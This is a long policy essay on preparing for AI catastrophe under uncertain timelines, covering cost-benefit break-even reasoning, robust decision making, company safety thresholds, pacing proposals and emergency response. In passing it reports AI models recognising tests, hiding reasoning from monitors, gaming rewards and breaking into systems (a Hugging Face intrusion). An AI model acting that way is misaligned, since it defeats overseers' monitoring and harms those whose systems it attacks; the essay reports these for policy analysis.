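The argument for waiting applies to releasing a dangerous system, but it mostly fails for preparation, which takes years and costs money but rarely does anything irreversible. Suppose there is the same 20% chance of a harm of 200, and preparing costs 4. It prevents 60% of the harm if it starts now, but only 15% if it starts once the danger is clear. Starting now is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 200 − 4 = 20. Waiting saves the money four times in five but is worth only 0.2 × (0.15 × 200 − 4) = 5.2. Waiting would be better only if the late start could still prevent more than 52% of the harm.

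How late preparation can start depends on how soon AI can do AI research by itself, because progress might then become much faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a programme that Congress funds for the fiscal year starting in October 2027 might begin after AI research has been automated.

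Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

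The same group has moved its forecast dates a long way, both later and earlier. In January it expected superintelligence around 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. By April one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August. Forecasts that move this much are a poor basis for a budget that works only if one date is right.

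Agents have done less well in tests of whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the original authors rejected both results, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. It also reports that the agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help, but struggled to judge which ideas deserved more work. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas within a day, and both finished with more than half of their budgets unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' papers and may have preferred their own approach.

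Even full automation might not cause runaway progress. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away. But he recommends planning for a wide range of dates and warns against using ignorance as a reason to carry on as usual.

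A finance minister can set priorities without deciding whether the 2027 or the 2036 forecast is right. Measures that take a few months should come first, because they help even if the early forecasts are right. Measures that take five years should also start now, because they will be ready in time only if the late forecasts are right and work begins before the evidence is in. The best project to postpone is one that takes a year and would soon go out of date.

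### What agencies should be required to show

US agencies generally have to show that the benefits of a major new rule justify its costs. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that they should do the same for catastrophic risks, including AI, instead of applying the precautionary principle. He proposes adding guidance on such risks to Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for cost-benefit analysis, and requiring agencies to explain their reasoning in words wherever the numbers depend on tiny chances of enormous losses.

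He argues in part that deep uncertainty makes no sense in practical policymaking. Like Knight on single cases, he thinks people who have to choose act as if they had a probability. He also cites the Dutch book argument, which shows how inconsistent odds can cost someone money. If a person sells a $1 bet on a catastrophe for 10 cents and a $1 bet against it for 80 cents to the same buyer, the seller takes in 90 cents and is certain to pay out $1.

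The argument shows less than he wants, because a ministry that spends $30 billion reveals only that it thinks the benefit is above the break-even point, not whether it believes in a risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10. Someone can also decline both bets and lose nothing. Phillips-Robins replies that nobody can decline to make policy. That is true, but ministers can choose a policy while still disagreeing about the probability.

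His conclusion is stronger than his argument against deep uncertainty. The precautionary principle can give an agency a reason to act, but it can't help the agency choose between spending $3 billion and $300 billion. Cost-benefit analysis can, if the agency shows the result for a range of probabilities and states how much risk it expects the rule to remove. In practice, the alternative to such analysis has often been to neglect the risk. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory analysis that tried to value protection against misaligned AI, and he notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. If an agency does that, no amount of spending to reduce those risks will break even in its analysis.

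### When somebody else bears most of the loss

A company that does the break-even calculation for itself gets a different answer from society's. Suppose an AI firm worth $500 billion can spend $2 billion to cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society. The owners can lose only what the firm is worth, so the measure is worth $500 million to them, and they would turn it down. To break even, they would need a reduction in risk 20 times larger than society would. Executives would die in an extinction like everyone else, which gives them some reason for care, but nearly all the harm would still fall on other people.

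Countries have the same problem on a smaller scale. A nation of five million that counts only its own citizens values them at $50 trillion, so a $30 billion programme has to cut the risk by 1 in 1,700, instead of 1 in 113,000, to justify its cost. Such a country will sensibly spend on protecting its own hospitals and power supply, and leave research that would protect the whole world to larger countries.

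Insurance can make a firm pay for some of the risk it creates. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, prefers it to rules based on risk management because no rule can prevent a harm that nobody foresaw, while insurance can still compensate the victims. Insurance suits harms after which the insurer can still pay and the victims can still claim, but it is much less suitable when one event harms all of an insurer's customers at once.

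Suppose an insurer sells 200 policies that each pay up to $1 billion, and each has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. Expected claims are $2 billion a year. If the claims are independent, $8 billion in reserve is enough in all but about one year in 4,000. If a single AI failure would trigger all 200 claims, the insurer needs $200 billion. Investors who want 8% a year for tying up that money would add $16 billion to the premiums, bringing them to nine times the expected claims. Most insurers would lower the limit or exclude AI, and an insurer with a low limit has little reason to care how far a disaster's losses exceed it.

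When the United States faced this problem with terrorism risk, it had the Treasury share insurers' largest losses, up to a cap of $100 billion a year. *Dark Speculation* points out that if the public ends up paying for AI damage, governments will need their own estimates of how large it could be. A public guarantee also weakens firms' reason to be careful unless they pay for it. Jones suggests considering a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, which would make firms contribute before anything goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman find that uniform regulation of this kind helps but is generally not enough, because a firm that uses AI to recommend films pays the same tax rate as one that uses it to run a power grid.

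A company's board can do the calculation twice, once counting only the company's own loss and once counting everyone's. It should pay for any measure that passes the first test. If a measure passes only the second, the board can pay for it anyway and accept lower profits, or ask the government to require it of every competitor. A regulator should ask for both results, because firms are likely to leave out the measures that pass only the second test.

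## Making a plan that holds up across futures and changes on signals set in advance

Once a government has a budget, it needs a plan, and any plan it makes now will rest on guesses about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to control. It can look for a robust action, one that does acceptably well across many plausible states of the world, instead of the best plan under the most likely guess. Around the turn of the century, analysts at RAND developed a method for finding such actions, called Robust Decision Making.

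Robust Decision Making grew out of an argument about prediction. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falklands, RAND analysts who distrusted computer models of combat challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight. Robust Decision Making uses models for insight too. Analysts run a model many times under different assumptions to find out where a plan fails.

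### A worked example

The analysts begin by writing down the possible actions, the uncertainties, a model that links actions to outcomes, and the measures of success. The example here uses invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, "catastrophe" means a lasting loss of human control.

A government can carry on as it is, run a five-year safety programme while AI development continues, or halt development for ten years and run the programme during the halt. It doesn't know whether dangerously capable AI is two years away or ten, or whether such AI will be easy or hard to control. In the model, there is no catastrophe if control is easy. If control is hard, catastrophe is certain without the programme, and each year of the programme completed before the AI arrives lowers the chance by 18 percentage points. The government wants to keep the chance of catastrophe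 to at most 15% in every future, without delaying AI's benefits by more than three years.

| Plan | Fast progress, easy control | Slow progress, easy control | Fast progress, hard control | Slow progress, hard control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0%, no delay | 0%, no delay | 100%, no delay | 100%, no delay |
| Prepare | 0%, no delay | 0%, no delay | 64%, no delay | 10%, no delay |
| Halt | 0%, 10 years | 0%, 10 years | 10%, 10 years | 10%, 10 years |

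Carrying on meets both goals only if control is easy. Halting misses the delay goal in every future. Preparing meets both goals unless progress is fast and control is hard. In that case, the AI arrives only two years into the five-year programme.

Next, analysts find the exact conditions under which a plan fails. The programme needs about 4.7 years to bring the chance down to 15%, so preparing fails if control is hard *and* dangerous AI arrives sooner than that. In a real study with dozens of uncertain inputs, analysts use a search algorithm to find an equally short description of the failures among thousands of runs.

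Knowing the weakness, the government can revise the plan so that it prepares as before but also pauses development for up to three years if AI reaches a set capability before the programme is complete. This lowers the chance of catastrophe in the fast, hard future from 64% to 10%, but it also delays development by three years in both fast futures, including the one where control turns out to be easy. The revised plan meets both goals in all four futures.

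The analysts then look for ways the revised plan could fail too. If people miss the signal, the chance of catastrophe in the fast, hard future returns to 64%, so the pause has to happen at least 91 times in 100 to keep the overall chance in that future at 15% or below. If each year of the programme removes 16 points instead of 18, five years of work still leave a 20% chance, and the plan fails whenever control is hard.

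The remaining choice is between the halt and the revised plan. The halt causes a ten-year delay in every future, but it doesn't depend on a signal. For a government that could accept that delay, the halt would meet its goals in every future. The choice of goals therefore matters as much as the choice of futures, and the people affected should debate both.

### One hundred climate models

Climate researchers have done this on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) builds 100 models by combining published projections of population and growth, climate models, costs of cutting emissions, and estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, it finds the best path for cutting emissions if that model were true. It then tests every path in every model, 10,000 pairs in all, and picks the path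 with the smallest maximum regret.

That path reaches zero net emissions in 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths get there later, and 30% only after 2100. When the team instead gave every model equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the best path reached zero nearly thirty years later than the robust one. Under the robust path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and stays at or below 2.6°C in every model. Across all 10,000 pairs, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C.

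The result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as big. The worst regrets arose in models where warming permanently slows economic growth, instead of reducing output one year at a time. Economists disagree about whether it does, so the decision to include those models matters a great deal. But when Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret instead of maximum regret, the path was nearly the same until 2050, which suggests the advice for the next few decades doesn't depend only on the worst case.

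There seems to be no comparable study of AI catastrophe. Jones's ten million runs come closest, but they used a single model and drew its inputs from assumed probabilities. Climate researchers could take their 100 models from the literature and can reject any that get the last fifty years wrong, but there is no record of AI takeovers to test a model against. For now, anyone planning for AI has to work with examples not much bigger than the one above.

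### Whether the probabilities come back in

In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine the norm behind this method, which is to choose the action that gives acceptable results in the widest range of futures. They call this robust satisficing and see its appeal, since the best plan under one person's best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that the evidence doesn't exclude. Picking the action with the highest minimum expected value avoids this problem, but it bases the choice on the most pessimistic estimate alone.

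Their main worry is that nobody can identify "the widest range" of futures without a way to measure it. In the worked example, carrying on succeeds in two futures out of four. Suppose an analyst splits each of the easy futures in two, according to whether an American or a Chinese firm is ahead. Carrying on now succeeds in four futures out of six, so its score has risen from a half to two-thirds, even though nobody has learned anything about AI. Counting each future once has the same effect as giving each the same probability. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that an influential 1972 paper on robustness in planning said so openly.

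One way out is to count probability estimates instead of futures, and ask under how many of them a plan has an acceptable expected result. Leonard Savage objected that anyone who puts weights on the estimates should act on their weighted average, and so has a single probability after all. With equal weight on 2% and 12%, for example, that probability is 7%. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that there may be no single correct estimate. The evidence may support only a vague opinion, and the set of estimates may describe how vague it is, in which case weights on the estimates aren't probabilities. The two aren't sure how persuasive this reply is, partly because the method's own advocates often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that there is a right answer to find. The reply doesn't work for counting futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

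The worry is a good reason to distrust any score of the form "acceptable in 83% of futures", but a weaker objection to the method as a whole. If a plan meets its goals in every future on the list, planners don't need to weight the futures. If it fails in one, they can ask how likely that future would have to be for the failure to matter. Robalino and Lempert did something like this in an early application, testing carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures and then mapping which policy was better at different probabilities of severe climate damage. Planners still have to decide which futures to put on the list, and for that they need some sense of what is plausible.

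Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting theory to explain why a planner should settle for acceptable results instead of counting how often each plan is *best*. Their argument carries over to AI. Suppose preparing is best on 60% of the estimates in a set and carrying on is best on 40%. If there are two versions of preparing, each best on 30% of the estimates, carrying on comes out ahead. Counting how often each plan is good enough avoids this problem, because the same estimate can count towards both versions.

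This works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Robust Decision Making usually defines it by regret, and regret changes when someone adds an option, which is how the lobbyist's proposal to race ahead changed the committee's choice. Mogensen and Thorstad give a further reason to use a fixed threshold for catastrophes. If runaway warming left the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe. They don't claim to have settled the matter, since another voting method may do better. The tools also lack a track record, because the policies people chose with them haven't had time to show their long-run results.

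### Acting early or acting late

An adaptive plan changes as people learn more, unlike the emissions paths in the climate study, which stay fixed. It consists of a first step to take now, signals to watch, triggers that set in advance how strong a signal must be to prompt a response, and responses that are ready to use.

The case for such plans starts from a problem that the first International AI Safety Report (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The worked example includes both mistakes. Pausing in the fast, easy future wastes three years, while not pausing in the fast, hard future leaves a 64% chance of catastrophe.

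A trigger doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to decide how sensitive to make it, and a more sensitive trigger brings more false alarms. But people can argue about how sensitive it should be before they know whose product a pause would delay, and they can prepare the response while there is time.

Planners can find signals to watch by listing the assumptions the plan depends on. The safety programme, for example, assumes that it will finish before dangerous AI arrives. The government can make this more likely by hiring more researchers. It can also pass a law now that allows it to order a pause later, in case the assumption still proves false. And it can watch for early signs that the assumption is failing, such as AI systems completing research tasks sooner than the schedule allowed.

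People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree to act if a dangerous capability appears, since someone who thinks it is thirty years off expects the promise to require nothing until then. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, made this point about such "if-then" commitments in 2025. It added that they depend on accurate tests of what AI can do, and judged that these tests were not on track to play the role people expected.

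### The firms' safety frameworks

Frontier AI companies have made the main attempt to use triggers for AI. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer uses its framework to name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One common example is the ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can test for this ability by having novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

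Other thresholds concern AI research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, AI crosses the highest of these if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A doubling of pace, which METR estimated at Anthropic, would be well below that threshold.

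If a trigger is precise enough, people can tell whether it has been met without having to interpret it. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, and Zvi quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. She had to work this out by comparing METR's report with the wording of the policy.

Some triggers have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give real help to someone making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar step for its ChatGPT agent two months later. In both cases the firm could add the safeguards and still sell the product.

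Promises to stop have held up less well. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional version of that promise, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. That may be true, but any competing developer could make the same argument, and the promise was meant for exactly the situations in which it would be hard to keep.

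Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frameworks of this kind, and all three have since changed their thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months later. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Firms should revise thresholds when they learn more about the danger. But while the firm alone can move a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because it learned something or because the change was convenient.

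### A wait between generations

By autumn 2026, senior people at both leading firms wanted limits that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Anthropic co-founder Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

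Amodei's essay of 30 November turned this into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams lists its elements, which Amodei presents as a minimum: risk assessments before a firm trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, outside evaluators inside the firms, a waiting period between model generations, and safety thresholds a firm must meet before going further.

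The waiting period is the most specific part. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, which would give researchers time for testing and security work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work.

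Suppose, as an invented example of the control rod's effect, that a firm takes six months to develop a model with AI's help, and that each new model halves the time needed for the next. Without a wait between models, the first four take a little over 11 months, and the total never exceeds a year, however many follow. With a 90-day wait between models, the first four take about 20 months, and the firm can never produce more than about four a year. A 14-day wait adds less than two months to the first four and allows up to 26 a year. The real effect would be smaller, because the firm could keep using its older models during the wait.

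The rule depends more on time than on test results. Unless the agency steps in, the wait ends on schedule, even if the tests have found a problem or barely begun. The rule also depends on where the firm draws the line between safety work and capabilities work. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic draws this line for itself under its 14-day rule, and compares that rule to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore. A law with the same exemption would need someone other than the firm to draw the line.

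Critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends entirely on a regulator nobody checks, and that rules written for firms with large legal teams will keep newcomers out. Congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Le Pogam's point about the regulator seems more useful to someone drafting a law, because it bears on who may extend the wait and who can appeal.

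Another objection is that China would use the time to overtake the US. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If that is right, limits on how American firms use AI in research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back public releases would shrink it even less, because Chinese firms would also have to wait for new models to learn from. These are one analysis's estimates of something nobody has tried, but they give reason to doubt that China would gain a full month on the US for every month of American delay.

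### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal relies on capability limits, with no fixed timetable. Pachocki suggests in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on a level of capability and promise not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. They would then set the next limit, and so on. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said that the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor the models.

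The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to guess the next token, a word or a piece of one. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91, and the model that began producing OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, which would put that probability at about 50%, but says he doesn't know what those abilities will be.

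His best argument for the measure is that nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which score. A test for known dangers may therefore miss the next one, while a limit on perplexity would also apply to abilities nobody has thought to test for. He also thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

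In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls this measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can make the model far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index.

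| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* similarly observes that almost three years of progress, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, hardly shows on OpenAI's published curve.

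Kaplan also expects firms to game the measure once something depends on it. A cap on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score at the expense of what people wanted. The cap might even restrict the better-behaved models. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models scored lower for misalignment than its smaller ones, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes these scores harder to trust.

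His figures are strong evidence against a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI's Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. He acknowledges its weaknesses, including that it doesn't measure reasoning and that firms are hard to compare. Kaplan would rely on tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors, and a wait before a firm uses a new model to build the next. He also concedes that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when told to. So pretraining does affect how well people can monitor a model, and firms that measured only finished models' abilities might notice this too late.

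### What a trigger needs

People have to be able to see the signal. Scores on public tests are easy to see, but they stop tracking progress once models get close to the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this in a test called MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A trigger set at 95% would never have gone off, however capable AI became. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own internal code, which rivals can't use to compute a matching figure.

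The measure must also be hard to satisfy without dealing with the danger. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less. More efficient training was enough to make the measure miss capable models, without any cheating.

Using two signals that fail in different ways makes it less likely that a dangerous model is missed. If each signal misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, independently of the other, both miss it only 9% of the time, which is just good enough for the plan in the worked example. A second signal also means more false alarms. If each signal gives a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one of them does so 19% of the time. The signals may not be independent, however, because a model that recognises tests could defeat both at once.

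The signal has to come early enough for people to respond, and faster progress requires a larger margin. If evaluators test every three months and take a month to report, and the firm needs another month to stop, a model could be past the threshold for five months before the firm stops. At twice the former pace, AI would advance as much in those five months as it used to in ten, so the threshold should be at least that far below the dangerous level. If research were ten times faster, the same procedure would need a margin equal to 50 months of progress at the former pace, and the government would do better to test every week.

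Finally, someone with the power to act must be required to do so. Anthropic's current training delay, for instance, lasts until Anthropic itself is satisfied. A legislature can name the official who must respond and set a deadline, but the default probably matters more. If development continues until the official orders a pause, any lawsuit, vacancy or request for more data that delays the decision also delays the pause. If the pause starts automatically and the official has to lift it, the same delays prolong the pause, which gives the firm a reason to produce the missing evidence quickly.

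## Preparing institutions and infrastructure for an AI emergency

A trigger is of little use if nobody can carry out the response, and some emergencies will begin without warning. Preparation therefore has to include the hospitals, power grids and public offices that would have to cope with the harm, most of which have no say in AI development. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so countries will need to keep functioning during them.

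### Avoid, defend and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a sequence in which someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Most policy for advanced AI tries to change what developers build or who can get it. Adaptation aims to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage, taking the capability and its spread as given.

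Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to look for flaws in the computers that run a city's power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. For instance, countries agree to trace and prosecute attackers, and monitoring finds intruders before they act. Defence is needed if the group attacks anyway. The grid operator uses its own AI to find and patch flaws, and utilities warn one another about attacks they have seen. Remedy is needed if the power fails. Hospitals switch to generators, engineers restart the grid as they have practised, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

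Suppose, for illustration, that avoidance prevents 30% of attempts, defence stops 60% of the remaining attacks, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed. Expected damage falls to 14% of what it would have been (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5), though no single measure reduces it by more than 60%. This calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, but an attacker who also brought down the telephone network would weaken both the warnings between utilities and the restart.

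Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt to AI as well as control the technology, because they expect controls to become harder to enforce as models get cheaper to train. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls can also block good uses. For example, keeping virology out of a model to stop it from helping bioterrorists also stops it from helping medical students learn the subject.

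### The first hours

AI firms will often be the first to notice a problem that needs an emergency response, because they hold the logs, but they may still react late. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' break-in at Hugging Face (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, says that California, New York and the European Union now require firms to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

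If firms have to report incidents only after someone is injured, the reports will often come too late. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require firms to write a "national security case" for each frontier model before release, and to report any event that weakens a claim in it. For example, if a firm had claimed that its model refuses to help with nerve agents, and a user bypassed the refusal, the firm would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if nobody was harmed.

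A rule this broad will produce false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, two of them about real emergencies, and its screening catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 52 alarms, 50 of them false. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed emergencies let harm build up undetected. The agency can probably tolerate 50 false alarms if its first response takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as calling the firm, saving the logs and putting a team on standby, but not if every alarm shuts down a data centre.

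Somebody has to take charge in an AI emergency, but AI incidents fit badly into agencies' existing responsibilities. Mengesha imagines a cyberattack that compromises safety procedures in a biology laboratory. A cyber agency, a health ministry and the police could each assume that another was handling it.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads Britain's defence against cyber threats, according to POST, Parliament's research service. A bill to strengthen the cyber resilience of essential services was still before the House of Commons in May 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", as Whittaker reports in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics,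 according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This shows that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how well they could respond.

American researchers have argued for federal preparation since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning because experts in those fields also prepare for threats of unknown form and timing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also thinks uncertainty calls for well-informed policymakers and a fast response. A government can test its readiness through exercises such as RAND's "Day After AGI", in which participants play the National Security Council's most senior members at a meeting where they must recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis.

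Frontier firms' safety frameworks are of limited help in coordinating an emergency response, because each mainly covers what that firm will do. Other dangerous fields have agreed ways to coordinate. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard way of classifying nuclear accidents, so nobody has to settle on terms during one. Mengesha proposes a registry for AI. A public authority would set out scenarios, and AI firms, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file what they would do in each, at what threshold and with what resources. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital planning to move its records to a cloud provider that plans to shut down in the same scenario.

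Firms have reasons to resist filing plans, since a filed plan limits what they can do later and mostly benefits others. Mengesha would reward good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and have firms post bonds that they forfeit if they don't act as promised. Attackers could also use the filings to find weaknesses, so access may have to be restricted to the organisations involved.

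Containing the incident means stopping the AI system or cutting it off from anything it could damage. A firm can switch off a model on its own servers, and a cloud provider can disconnect a customer, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or a stolen copy. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to protect model weights better, which would leave fewer copies out of reach. The Future Society says that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. A president who ordered a shutdown would therefore have to take the companies' word that they had obeyed.

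Officials also have to keep the public informed while others spread falsehoods. The Alan Turing Institute has warned that people already use AI after terrorist attacks to spread disinformation and incite violence (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). For incidents that cross borders, Chatham House suggests building on existing bodies instead of waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

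### Keeping services running and recovering

A hospital or water company can decide how long it could work without its computers, even though it can't contain a rogue AI system. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that critical infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of these companies sell security products, so they have a motive to issue such warnings, but the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier makes this one hard to dismiss.

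Many hospitals have generators, and grid operators plan for restarts after storms, but these preparations are less useful against an attacker who is still in the system. Engineers have to rebuild from copies the attacker couldn't reach and check each part before reconnecting it, whereas after a storm they can repair the lines and reconnect them. Ireland's health service needed about four months to restore its systems after a ransomware attack in May 2021, even though the criminals handed over the decryption key within a week.

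Organisations then have to learn from what happened. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't hear about. They also say that little is known about how attackers use AI. Filling these gaps requires investigators with access to the firms' records.

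### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and remain a tool that people control. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance where the harm will come from. They doubt that anyone can assess a model's dangers well enough before release to rely on precaution. Making firms pay for harm afterwards works better, but it is often unclear who caused the harm.

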